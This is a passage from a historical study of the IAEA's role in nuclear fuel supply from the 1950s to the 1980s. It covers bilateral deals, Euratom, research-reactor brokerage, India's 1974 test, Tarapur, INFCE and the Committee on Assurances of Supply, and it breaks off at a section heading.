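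Weak demand explains why the Agency's store was empty in the late 1950s better than it explains what happened afterwards. Fischer describes the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, ordered in 1963, as the first truly competitive nuclear power station. Orders then surged in the United States, and later in Western Europe, Japan and elsewhere, but Agency supply did not grow with them. Mexico and Yugoslavia later obtained American power reactors through the Agency, probably because they preferred not to be seen buying from a superpower, but the Agency's part was a formality.

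### Why suppliers sold directly

In 1954 the US Congress rewrote the law that had kept American nuclear technology from other countries. The first agreement under the new Act came in May 1955, with Turkey, more than two years before the Agency existed. By the end of 1958 governments had concluded 68 bilateral agreements for nuclear assistance: 45 by the United States, 12 by Britain, nine by the Soviet Union and two by Canada. The Agency did not sign its own supply agreements until May 1959. The earliest buyers therefore could not use the Agency, and later ones could already deal directly with supplier governments.

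According to Fischer, that route was also simpler and quicker than going through the Agency, and no more expensive. The 1959 price rules help explain why it was no more expensive, since they gave the Agency terms in line with those of other customers and so left it no margin to undercut a direct sale. A buyer that used the Agency also had to submit its project to the Board for approval.

The head start mattered more because the United States did not want to move its uranium trade to the Agency. Many members of Congress preferred direct supply because it let them decide who received American uranium and keep it from governments they distrusted, such as the Soviet Union and its allies. Paragraph J would have taken that choice away. The two superpowers were also using research reactors to win friends. Senator John Pastore, an advocate of nuclear energy, warned that if the Soviet Union was first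 to bring atomic power to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". Cole, who had chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy before he went to Vienna, complained that his own country's agreements were undercutting the Agency. He demanded a change of policy but did not get one.

The documents most strongly support the explanation that states bypassed Article IX because suppliers had a political interest in direct ties. This explains American conduct both before and after the Agency had supplies to offer. The evidence for a commercial motive is weaker. American companies made nearly all the reactors and fuel that passed through Agency projects, so they got the sale even when the Agency's name was on the contract. However, a direct seller could combine fuel with other services that the Agency did not have, as the United States did in its largest deal of the period, with Western Europe.

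### Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), made up of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, came into being on 1 January 1958. Western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union planning to use nuclear power on a large scale, which made it the Agency's best prospective market. In August 1958, the US Congress approved a joint US-Euratom programme to build nuclear power stations there. The United States would supply the enriched fuel, guarantee its fabrication and its working life in the reactor, and provide a market for the plutonium it produced, while the Agency could offer only uranium.

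Euratom's treaty also created a Supply Agency with the exclusive right to make contracts for nuclear materials on behalf of users in the six countries, and made their civil fissile material the Community's property. On paper, this was closer to a common pool than anything the IAEA achieved. But the Supply Agency does little to explain why the IAEA lacked European customers, because it could have bought from the IAEA as easily as from the United States. It also began work only in June 1960, more than a year after the American agreement had entered into force, and that agreement did more to determine where the fuel would come from.

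The United States also agreed to let Euratom inspect the fuel under its own controls instead of the IAEA's. Cole fought the decision, sending telegrams to Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission and then to Eisenhower in May 1958. Robert McKinney, the American member of the Agency's Board, warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Strauss sided with Cole, arguing that other regions might also set up their own bodies to avoid international inspection. Although the IAEA was his own creation, Eisenhower accepted the advice of the State Department, which wanted to strengthen Western European institutions and bind West Germany into them. There was also a practical argument for Euratom, which already had a control system when the IAEA did not.

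### Dislike of inspection and the Cold War

Some buyers disliked the idea of Agency inspectors. India led the resistance in the Statute negotiations. Its chief delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to powers that would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states they helped. When the United States proposed in the 1960s to replace its own inspectors abroad with the Agency's, every partner except Japan objected at first. They were on friendly terms with the Americans and did not want inspectors who might come from hostile countries.

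But a buyer could not escape inspection by going directly to the United States, whose bilateral agreements were the model for the safeguards in the Statute. The Soviet Union was more lenient, requiring only a promise of peaceful use and the return of used fuel. The Agency had no safeguards system in its first year, and this seems to have done more harm than the prospect of inspection. Fischer lists the lack of an effective system among the reasons the United States dealt directly with buyers. Later in the 1960s, most countries that bought American fuel had to accept Agency inspectors whether or not they bought it through the Agency, yet they still bought it directly. If dislike of inspection had been the main obstacle, this change should have brought the Agency more customers.

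Cold War distrust did more damage, mainly to the original goal of disarmament. American interest in a real pool had depended on Soviet participation, and the Soviet Union offered only a token 50 kilograms. Moscow also resented having an American as Director General. The Board met 84 times between October 1957 and June 1958, and needed 25 meetings to decide whether to hire the first staff for a safeguards division. These quarrels delayed the inspection system and reinforced Congress's preference for choosing its own customers.

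They do not explain why an American ally with a reactor to fuel would ignore an American offer held open for 20 years. The ally did not need the offer because it could get the same uranium directly from the United States, without asking the Board. When relations between the superpowers improved after 1963, the Agency's inspections expanded quickly, but it still had no nuclear material in its store.

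### Inspecting other states' trade

The Agency supplied so little material that its inspectors depended on the Statute's provision for safeguards on request. The draft of early 1956 let the parties to a bilateral deal request safeguards, and under most of the American agreements the Agency was expected to take over inspection from the United States eventually. At the 1956 conference Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed that a state should also be able to request safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Cynics doubted that any government would ask to be inspected. The conference accepted the proposal, but the committee that tidied the text did not bother to add a way of recovering the cost. The clause later became a legal basis for inspection under the NPT.

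In 1958 Japan became the first country to ask the Agency to inspect its trade with another, when it proposed Agency safeguards on its nuclear programme with the United States. Washington agreed in principle to accept them once the Agency was ready, which took several years. The Board devised special rules for one Japanese research reactor in 1959, and in January 1961 it approved a general system for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. The Agency carried out its first inspection in Norway in 1962. The United States invited it to practise on four American reactors.

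In June 1963 the Soviet Union, which had opposed the safeguards system, voted to extend it to reactors of any size. Fischer gives several possible reasons, including calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but he has no doubt that the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's emerging nuclear programme. The Board adopted a fuller system in 1965 and extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

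Meanwhile, bilateral trade gave the inspectors work. The United States decided to require Agency safeguards in every new or amended bilateral agreement, except those with Euratom. Its partners were reluctant but gave way, because they still depended on American supplies and many of their agreements were due for amendment. In September 1963, the United States, Japan and the Agency signed the first significant agreement to result from this policy, which placed all American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan under Agency safeguards. Britain arranged the same for its sales to Japan.

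Under Eisenhower's plan, control over fuel was supposed to give inspectors access to the reactors that used it. It did, but the United States and other supplier governments held that control, so the Agency depended on them for enforcement too. If a recipient breaks its undertakings, the Statute lets the Board order a halt to assistance and call for the return of materials. Because the Agency had no uranium of its own to withhold, such an order could be effective only if the supplier obeyed it.

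In mid-1964 the Agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants, and the safeguards budget had grown from $354,000 in 1965 to nearly $1.3 million.

The NPT, which entered into force in March 1970, removed the link between inspection and supply for the states without nuclear weapons that joined it. The treaty's safeguards covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, whatever its origin, so these states could no longer avoid inspectors by changing suppliers or making their own fuel.

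## Fuel for research reactors through the IAEA, 1959 to the present

The Agency had almost no material in its own store, but it could still act as a broker. Since 1959 it has arranged for states to receive uranium, plutonium and sometimes whole reactors from other states, nearly always for research. Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes, and do not generate electricity. Most are small, and those that use enriched uranium need kilograms of it, while a power station needs tonnes.

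### From request to delivery

Under Article XI of the Statute, a member that wants material for a peaceful project applies to the Agency and explains the project's purpose and extent. The Agency may send experts to examine the project. The Board must then consider whether the project is useful and technically sound, whether the applicant has the plans, money and staff to carry it out, and whether its safety standards are adequate. It must also consider whether the applicant is unable to get what it needs by itself, how to share resources fairly, the special needs of poorer regions, and any other relevant matters. But the article requires only "due consideration" of these matters, so the Board can approve a request from a state that could easily have bought the material elsewhere.

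An article in the IAEA's bulletin, written after the General Conference of September 1973, describes how the Agency usually brokered supplies. The secretariat analysed each request and sent it to the Board, which normally approved it after a very brief discussion. From 1968 the Director General could arrange small supplies for research and tell the Board afterwards. Because the Agency had no stock, the secretariat also had to find a supplier. It took account of any preference the applicant had, and otherwise asked the governments likely to have the material. Sometimes one country supplied the uranium and another processed it into the required form.

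The parties then signed two contracts. In the project agreement, the recipient promised the Agency not to use the material for any military purpose and accepted the safeguards it specified. The supply agreement set the quantity, price and delivery terms. The IAEA's *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance to Mexico* (1967) contains such a pair, under which the United States supplied a sub-critical assembly, a training device that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Later, the Agency, the recipient and the supplier often signed a single project and supply agreement instead. Normally the recipient paid the supplier's usual price and the Agency added no fee.

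Legal title to the material can pass from the supplier to the Agency and then to the recipient, or directly from the supplier to the recipient, according to *New Framework for the Utilization of Nuclear Energy in the 21st Century*, a set of 2006 talking points by Rautenbach, then the Agency's legal adviser. In the first sale, title passed through the Agency.

### Three tonnes of uranium for Japan

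In September 1958 the Japanese government asked the Agency for natural uranium for JRR-3, the first reactor Japan designed itself. The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute was to build it at Tokai as a heavy-water research reactor with a heat output of 10 megawatts. The request covered about half the uranium the reactor needed. The Agency invited tenders, and Canada offered the metal free of charge.

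The contracts of 24 March 1959, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (1959), cover between 3,000 and 3,200 kilograms of uranium. Canada gave the uranium to the Agency, which sold it to Japan for $35.50 a kilogram, or between $106,500 and $113,600 in all. The Agency's only expenses for the uranium were testing and handling. The sale contradicts Fischer's statement that the Agency never had occasion to charge for nuclear services.

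The Agency became the owner without needing a warehouse:

| Stage | Who held title | Where the uranium was |
|---|---|---|
| Canada forged the metal, and the Agency could have samples tested | Canada | Canada |
| Canada handed over the documents of title | The Agency | Canada |
| The Agency passed title to Japan, and Japan paid | Japan | Canada, for collection within four days |
| Japan made the metal into fuel and ran the reactor | Japan | Japan, under the Agency's conditions |

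Even after the sale, Japan needed the Agency's written consent to use the uranium for any other project or to send it abroad. It needed the same consent to export the plutonium that the reactor would make. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. Running at full power for 300 days a year, JRR-3 could have made nearly 3 kilograms a year, reaching the Agency's present 8-kilogram threshold for a possible bomb in about three years.

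Natural uranium was plentiful, so Japan had little need of a broker. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *天然ウラン受入れに関する国際原子力機関との協定締結について* (April 1959) gives mainly diplomatic reasons for buying through the IAEA. Japan's policy was to make the Agency the centre of international nuclear cooperation, and being its first customer had raised Japan's standing there. The Commission also reported that Japan had insisted on and obtained a price below the international market level. That discount was possible because Canada had waived payment, so it is weak evidence of what the Agency could offer an ordinary customer.

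According to Fischer, Canada and Japan also wanted to use a real shipment to force the Board, which was deadlocked over safeguards, to decide on some. In January 1959, after several days of argument, it approved a set of rules for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. Japan was to report twice a year on where the uranium was, stamp a serial number on every fuel element and record how much uranium each contained to within half a kilogram. It also had to report any incident in which it lost more than 150 kilograms. Inspectors would have access at all times to the places, records and people concerned, but the Agency did not plan to send any until the reactor was about to start.

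The sale of uranium to Japan had helped to start the inspection system, but in March 1962, the year JRR-3 first ran, the Board cancelled the safeguards against diversion of that uranium. The general rules that the Board had adopted the year before exempted small quantities of natural uranium, and the IAEA (1962) told Japan by letter that its supply fell below the limit.

### Later recipients and suppliers

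The IAEA's work as a broker grew more in number of deliveries than in weight. The IAEA article counts about 160 transactions in the six years before it appeared, or roughly 27 a year, ranging from a few milligrams to several kilograms. This is a count of individual transactions, not of project and supply agreements. Much of the material was used in neutron sources, radiation detectors and measurements of nuclear data. Most of these research supplies were too small to require safeguards, so Eisenhower's idea of exchanging fuel for inspection applied mainly to the reactors.

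The United States was the most frequent supplier. In 1959 it offered to donate $50,000 worth of material a year, and it did so from 1960, though recipients paid for fabrication and transport. West Germany donated training reactors to Argentina and Mexico. The United States also supplied enriched uranium for a Moroccan research reactor under a three-party contract (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 2 December 1983*, 1984). It later agreed to help Poland obtain research reactor fuel (IAEA, *Agreement Among the Government of the Republic of Poland*). China became a supplier with its miniature reactors. Under the IAEA's *Project and Supply Agreement* with Nigeria and China, Nigeria received one of these reactors and the enriched uranium to run it.

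The Agency let some states receive American nuclear material even though they had no cooperation agreement of their own with the United States. American law requires such an agreement before significant nuclear exports. It is called a 123 agreement, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs it. The Agency has had its own agreement with the United States since 1959. The text, which the non-profit group NTI has put online, covers activities that any member sets up under the Agency's aegis or with its help.

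### A kilogram for Indonesia

A later contract with Indonesia shows how a supplier retained influence. Indonesia wanted uranium for targets, small pieces of material that operators place in a reactor so that some of the uranium-235 splits. A radioisotope centre at Serpong would then chemically extract molybdenum-99, xenon-133 and iodine-131 from the targets for medical use. The contract provided for 1,020 grams of uranium enriched to at most 93.3%. This amount contains no more than 952 grams of uranium-235, under 4% of the Agency's 25-kilogram threshold.

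Article IX requires members to deliver what they have offered "without delay", but in the Indonesian contract the Agency undertook to "request the United States to permit the transfer and export" of the uranium. The American government could therefore refuse a shipment after the Agency had approved the project. Under the contract, which the IAEA published in its information circular (INFCIRC) series, neither the Agency nor the United States took on any obligation for the project beyond those specified.

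A supplier can also keep some control after delivery. Rautenbach notes that a supply agreement has to allow for national laws on export licences and consent rights. Under a consent right, the recipient must ask the supplier before doing certain things with the material, such as reprocessing it or passing it to another country. Consent rights matter for isotope production because only a small part of the uranium-235 in a target splits, so most of the HEU remains after the medical isotopes are removed.

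### From highly enriched to low-enriched fuel

Britain and the United States had kept the option of supplying HEU for research, and reactor designers used it because HEU packs a lot of uranium-235 into a small core, which gives experimenters an intense beam of neutrons. Most of the world's research reactors date from the 1960s and 1970s, and many needed HEU for their experiments. These reactors left weapons-usable material at universities and laboratories, sometimes in large quantities. *Cooperative effort sees Japanese HEU transfer completed*, from World Nuclear News, describes the removal of 45 kilograms of HEU from one facility at Kyoto University. If all of it was enriched to 93%, that was nearly enough for two implosion bombs by Holdren's figures.

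In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert research reactors that used highly enriched uranium to low-enriched uranium (LEU). If the enrichment of a fuel element falls from 93% to 19.75%, just below the limit for LEU, the element needs about 4.7 times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235. It also needs a little extra uranium-235, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Since the core could not simply be enlarged, fuel designers had to develop compounds that fit more uranium into each cubic centimetre. From 1979 the Agency convened specialist meetings and published technical guides to conversion, as Adelfang recounts in a history of its work.

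World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports that 71 reactors have been converted since 1978. Two of them were Chinese miniature reactors that Ghana and Nigeria had obtained through the Agency, each with about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Ghana switched to low-enriched uranium in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018, and China took the old fuel back. Removal has continued elsewhere, and by May 2022 the United States had received more than 30 kilograms of HEU from three Japanese sites, according to World Nuclear News' *HEU from three Japanese sites transported to USA* (2022).

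Conversion to LEU prevents a thief or a government from making a bomb directly from the fuel, but it does less to restrain a state that has centrifuges. With tails of 0.25%, uranium at 19.75% has already received about 91% of the separative work needed to reach 90%, compared with 70% for ordinary power reactor fuel at 4.5%. Supplying research reactor fuel freely is therefore unwise even when it is LEU, although a typical delivery is small.

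### What the broker could promise

States without nuclear weapons noticed early that brokerage gave them no reserve. At a conference in September 1968 they asked the Agency to consider a fund of fissionable material for their benefit, and especially for developing countries. The Director General asked France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States about larger supplies. According to the IAEA article, they replied that they would supply material through the Agency on the same terms as they did directly. Most of the material offered before 1960 was still unused, which supported their position. The General Conference took note of the replies and did not set up a fund.

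The same article concludes that the material on offer had been sufficient and that more would be available if needed. This was fair for research, but the Agency had hardly tested the claim on anything larger. Mexico had only just made the first request for the Agency to arrange enrichment for a full-scale power reactor. In September 1973 the Director General, Sigvard Eklund, was urging suppliers to provide developing countries with enough power reactor fuel on less stringent conditions. Fischer later judged that even the brokering role "came to little". Many buyers still deal with suppliers directly. Egypt, for example, has a ten-year contract with a subsidiary of Russia's Rosatom for LEU components for one of its research reactors, according to the trade publication Power Technology.

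These deliveries are weak evidence on whether secure fuel can persuade a state to forgo enrichment. A few kilograms for a research reactor would never justify the cost of an enrichment plant, so most recipients gave up nothing by relying on others. But the deliveries do show that a broker can promise little to a state that fears being cut off. In the JRR-3 contract, the Agency undertook only to use its "best efforts" to deliver on time, and if it failed, it owed Japan at most a refund, less handling costs. Japan could have found other uranium. Iran had fewer choices in 2009, when it asked the Agency for new fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor. The Agency could only pass the request to governments that had fuel, and after talks with them failed, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself.

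## Supply shocks and the search for assurances, 1974 to 1987

Most states bought their reactor fuel directly from the United States and saw little need for an Agency reserve. Two events in the summer of 1974 made American supply look less certain. India exploded a nuclear device, which led supplier governments to tighten their terms, and a few weeks later the United States ran out of enrichment capacity to sell.

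### India's test

India set off a nuclear device underground on 18 May 1974. The official yield was 12 kilotons, though Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* gives about 8 as more likely. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that started up in July 1960. Canada paid $9.5 million of the reactor's $17 million cost as foreign aid, according to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales. CIRUS used heavy water from the United States and ran on natural uranium, so India needed a reprocessing plant, which it had built, but no enrichment plant.

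Neither supplier had required safeguards. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and its government maintained that it had kept its word because the explosion was peaceful, a step towards new methods of mining and oil recovery. The idea was respectable at the time, as both superpowers had tested explosives for civil engineering and Article V of the NPT promises other parties the benefits of such explosions. But the treaty also forbids states without nuclear weapons to make any nuclear explosive, and India had refused to sign it. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a US diplomatic cable written on the day of the test, records that Washington had told India in 1970 that it would not accept an explosion using CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. Washington was slower to admit its own part. The historian Jayita Sarkar notes in *Not Much beyond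 "Carterpuri"* (2019) that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that American materials might have contributed.

CIRUS was not short of fuel, so a guarantee of reactor fuel would not have prevented the test. Supplier governments still responded by changing the terms on which they sold fuel and technology to all buyers.

### Tighter terms

Canada cut off nearly all nuclear assistance to India and then demanded that its other customers accept stricter conditions, including a Canadian say over reprocessing. From January 1977 it stopped uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan for about a year because they had not yet accepted these conditions. Japan and West Germany lost a supplier even though both had already joined the NPT and renounced nuclear weapons.

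Canada and the United States also helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NB Media Co-op, *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, 2024). Seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975, and in January 1978 a larger group sent the IAEA a common set of export guidelines. Members would sell listed nuclear items only under safeguards and with the buyer's promise not to use them for any nuclear explosive, which closed the gap that India had used. They would also exercise "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Many buyers saw this as a cartel of rich countries rewriting the "fullest possible exchange" promised in Article IV. The suppliers also disagreed among themselves. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) describes how France and West Germany, which had reactors and fuel plants to sell, resisted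 Washington.

### The closed order book

The United States was short of enrichment capacity, for reasons that had little to do with India. In 1974 it was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale, from three government plants originally built for weapons. From 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission required customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery and to commit for at least ten years. Customers who needed a first delivery between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

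According to the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), European utilities held back their requests in the spring, hoping to buy from the new European ventures Urenco and the French-led Eurodif, in which Iran later took a stake. At the end of May American officials expected European requests for seven reactors, but a month later they had requests for 33. By then the oil crisis had led governments to enlarge their nuclear programmes, and doubts had grown about whether the European plants would be ready in time.

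The three American plants could supply reactors with a combined output of about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if they used more natural uranium for each kilogram of product. Signed contracts already covered 273,000 megawatts and requests for another 91,000 were waiting, so demand exceeded even the higher capacity by 44,000 megawatts.

The Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing contracts on 9 June, except with Egypt, Israel and Iran, to which President Richard Nixon had promised fuel. On 6 August it announced how it would divide the remaining capacity. It granted ordinary contracts for all 15 waiting American requests and 33 foreign ones. For the other 45 foreign requests, it granted contracts that would take effect only if American regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, which would have reduced the need for enriched uranium. Nixon promised these customers that the United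 States would supply them in any case, but no company had yet firmly committed to building the new plant this might require.

The United States had promised foreign buyers "equitable access" to its enrichment services, which it explained as first come, first served. That rule would have given ordinary contracts to 25 of Japan's 27 requests but only one of Western Europe's 33. Officials therefore took six contracts from Japan, although it had followed the published rule, and gave five to France, West Germany and Spain and one to Puerto Rico.

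Mexico's place in the queue would have earned it only conditional contracts, but it received two ordinary ones because the United States had already agreed to supply Mexico's reactors under three-party agreements with the IAEA. This is a rare case of Agency brokerage giving a power-reactor customer something that a direct purchase would not have. The agreements stated that the Agency itself guaranteed nothing.

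Buyers had learned that a dominant supplier could fail them because it had nothing left to sell, even though no government had cut off a customer for political reasons. GAO warned that buyers would turn to other sources or build their own, and that the United States would then lose much of its influence over their nuclear policies. The US government took no new long-term orders for about five years.

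### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act

When the United States sought customers again, a new law restricted its exports. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978, barred exports of nuclear fuel to a state without nuclear weapons unless that state accepted "full-scope" safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all its nuclear plants, including those it had built without foreign help. The rule covered licence applications filed from September 1979, and earlier applications for shipments that would begin after 10 March 1980, even under agreements signed long before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over export licensing, had to apply the rule. The president could override it, and Congress could then overrule the president.

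Carter's officials had opposed such a rule in 1977, according to a legal memorandum in the record of the U.S. Senate (1980) hearings on fuel for India. Several members of Congress thought the rule would bring more countries under full-scope safeguards. The officials feared it would instead send customers to other suppliers or encourage them to build their own plants, and objected particularly to imposing it on countries that had built reactors counting on American fuel. The compromise was to include the grace period and the president's power to override the rule.

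Events in West Germany soon supported the officials. In February 1979 a utility ended its American contract for the Philippsburg-2 reactor, and another cancellation followed in April. In a letter to the NRC, the U.S. Department of Energy (1979) reported that the first utility had no complaint about the quality of the American service or its production schedule, but feared that the new law would delay its export licences. The department expected to lose two more German contracts, both for reactors that had been running for seven years, and all four customers were turning to a European enricher. The full-scope rule did not exclude West Germany, which belonged to the NPT, but uncertainty about the licences was enough to drive its utilities away. Urenco, which West Germany partly owned, became the new supplier for Philippsburg-2. Doubts about American supply therefore helped enrichment spread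 outside the United States, though in a plant shared by three countries.

### Tarapur

India was the first country to test the full-scope rule. Its Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, had two American reactors. Under a 1963 agreement the United States would supply all their enriched uranium for 30 years. In return India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there, which ruled out a second supplier. It also agreed to accept safeguards on the fuel, keep it out of weapons and reprocess it only with American consent.

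Deliveries began to slip after 1975, when the United States changed its internal procedures. In March 1978 Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha (1978), the lower house of India's parliament, that 7.6 tonnes of fuel due the previous September had still not left, although Carter had promised it during a visit in January. By September 1978 the station was running below capacity to save fuel, and one yearly shipment had to go by air to keep India's fabrication plant working.

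In May 1980 the NRC declined to license two further shipments, totalling 38 tons. India had refused full-scope safeguards, and the NRC held that the rule applied to any export after 10 March. The State Department replied that India had applied before the filing deadline, and that only American delays had pushed the shipments past March. Carter overrode the NRC in June. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them.

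At Senate hearings that June, Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, argued that if the United States defaulted, India would consider itself free of its own promises. It could then reprocess the used fuel and take Tarapur out of IAEA safeguards, which no country had ever done. He argued that a cut-off would also strengthen those in India and elsewhere who wanted a complete national fuel cycle. Christopher had strategic reasons as well, since the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan and was offering to supply Tarapur's fuel.

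Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, answered that India had used American heavy water to make a bomb and then lied about it. The used fuel at Tarapur contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, about 125 times the IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb. Rowen called the plutonium a kind of hostage, because the United States had to keep delivering fuel or lose its control over it. He added that the agreement would expire in 1993 anyway. Senator John Glenn thought that if the United States made an exception for India, it would be extremely difficult to refuse anyone else.

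Rowen called India's position "blackmail", and *US blackmail*, a 1978 Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, used the word for the American position. The editorial complained that Washington had just approved enriched uranium for Western Europe, although Euratom's members, led by France, had refused to open the talks on revised agreements that the new Act required.

One of the two shipments arrived. In April 1981 American officials told an Indian delegation that US law left no hope of further fuel and suggested ending the agreement amicably. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, reported this in a parliamentary debate (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). He said that some delays had been long enough to almost amount to default, and that a domestic law could not change an existing agreement that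 had the force of a treaty.

India had the better legal case, because the 1963 agreement did not require full-scope safeguards and the plutonium for the test had come from another reactor. The American case was about trust, because in Washington's reading of the CIRUS terms India had already broken one promise of peaceful use, and it would not rule out further explosions. A guarantor would have had to choose between them.

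France took over Tarapur's fuel supply with American agreement, and its first fuel arrived in May 1983. Business India (1993) credits this with averting a confrontation in which India might have lifted safeguards from the used fuel and reprocessed it. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France also decided to stop as the ten-year arrangement neared its end. The American cut-off had neither closed Tarapur nor brought India's other plants under safeguards. Those plants did not depend on imported enriched uranium, so withholding it gave the United States little leverage over them.

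### The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation

While the Act was going through Congress, Carter was trying to persuade other countries to give up plutonium as a fuel. In April 1977 he proposed an international study of alternative fuel cycles and of ways to assure supplies for countries that shared American non-proliferation aims. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) opened in Washington that October and ended in Vienna in February 1980. At the opening, Carter suggested an international fuel bank. Sixty-six countries took part in INFCE, including India and others outside the NPT. They joined on the understanding that it was a technical study whose results would bind no one, according to the European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980).

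INFCE's eight working groups covered uranium and heavy water, enrichment, assurance of supply, reprocessing, fast breeder reactors (which can make more fissile material than they use), used fuel, waste, and advanced fuel cycles. Australia, the Philippines and Switzerland jointly chaired the group on supply, whose findings were published as the IAEA's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, Vol. 3* (1980). The group treated a well-functioning market as the main protection for buyers and considered two additions for emergencies: a network through which uranium holders would help a customer in trouble, and a fuel bank. INFCE as a whole recommended gradual steps towards a more stable and uniform supply system, compatible with non-proliferation, but left governments to work out what those steps should be.

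Washington had hoped for technical grounds to prefer fuel cycles without separated plutonium. INFCE found instead that every fuel cycle carried some proliferation risk but none was inherently incompatible with non-proliferation, because the risk depended on particular and changing circumstances. It concluded that new technical processes could make only a limited contribution to reducing that risk. It also found that the decision to acquire nuclear weapons was political, and that civil nuclear power was neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make such weapons. It said fast breeders could have a major long-term role in countries that imported much of their uranium.

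These conclusions partly reflected who wrote them. Britain and Japan, which both had reprocessing plants, led the group on reprocessing, and Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union led the one on breeders. Countries that had invested heavily in plutonium were unlikely to sign a finding that they should abandon it. The European Commission, which reported the results with satisfaction, also wanted to keep the option of recycling plutonium. But INFCE also found that recycling plutonium in ordinary light-water reactors was unlikely to save much money, and that some countries valued it mainly for energy independence and security of supply.

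That last finding exposed a conflict within American policy. If countries wanted plutonium because they feared losing their uranium supply, then every delayed licence strengthened the case for reprocessing. The European Commission observed that INFCE had not removed the fear that certain governments would keep disrupting nuclear trade unilaterally. INFCE ranked institutional measures above better safeguards and technical changes for reducing proliferation risks. These measures included fewer enrichment and reprocessing plants, under multinational ownership where possible, and international storage of plutonium, which a separate IAEA group was already discussing.

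### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

In June 1980 the IAEA's Board created the Committee on Assurances of Supply to advise on how to make supplies of nuclear material, equipment, technology and fuel services more predictable over the long term, "in accordance with mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation", and on what the Agency's role should be. About 50 member states attended its meetings. They agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus, so in practice a few suppliers or buyers could hold up any text.

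The United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982) describes the Committee's first five sessions. The Committee listed eight possible subjects and began with two, giving each a working group. One group collected draft principles for nuclear cooperation, and the other considered emergency and back-up mechanisms. A third subject, procedures for revising agreements, was due for a first discussion in October 1982.

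Two questions divided the members most sharply. The first was prior consent, the right suppliers kept to approve or refuse certain uses of material they had delivered. Suppliers considered this right essential because an objection would come too late once a customer had separated plutonium. Many wanted to decide case by case so that they could consider the customer's conduct at the time. Buyers replied that this let a foreign government supervise their energy policy for decades. They wanted consent in advance for a whole programme, because a utility planning a reprocessing plant or a breeder needed to know, before it spent the money, whether it could use its own fuel.

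Suppliers and buyers also disagreed about changes to existing contracts. Suppliers could point to CIRUS, where a loosely worded promise from 1956 had proved worthless to them by 1974, and argue that old terms had to keep up with new risks. Buyers could cite Tarapur and reply that a reactor lasts 30 years or more, and its owner cannot redesign it each time a foreign legislature changes the rules. They would accept revision by mutual agreement, but not a supplier's freedom to stop deliveries until they gave in. States that had joined the NPT also complained that they had accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities and still faced new conditions.

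The division was not simply between rich and poor countries. France sold reactors and enrichment, yet at the Agency's 1980 General Conference it called for an organised market with guaranteed supply at a reasonable price. Japan and much of Western Europe had advanced industrial economies but had still suffered from American and Canadian decisions. Uranium suppliers had less to gain from binding principles than almost anyone, because these would mostly limit what suppliers could do.

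Emergency mechanisms were easier to discuss because no one had to settle who was to blame for a cut-off. The Yugoslav delegation submitted a paper that outlined one, and the secretariat described four more. In April 1982 the Committee agreed to base a detailed design on the Yugoslav paper and reported good prospects for a consensus on principles. But the work never produced a mechanism backed by a stock of fuel. Any rule for releasing fuel raised the disputed conditions again, since a supplier that had stopped deliveries to enforce its policy was unlikely to want an emergency fund to replace them.

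The Committee went into abeyance in 1987 without agreeing on principles. At the IAEA's General Conference that September, governments were still repeating the same positions, even about safety equipment after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. According to IAEA records, Canada said that it could supply safety technology directly to a country only under a bilateral nuclear agreement, and the Iranian prime minister, Mir-Hossein Mousavi, sent a message accusing the great powers of monopolising nuclear knowledge.

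### The Geneva conference and the loss of urgency

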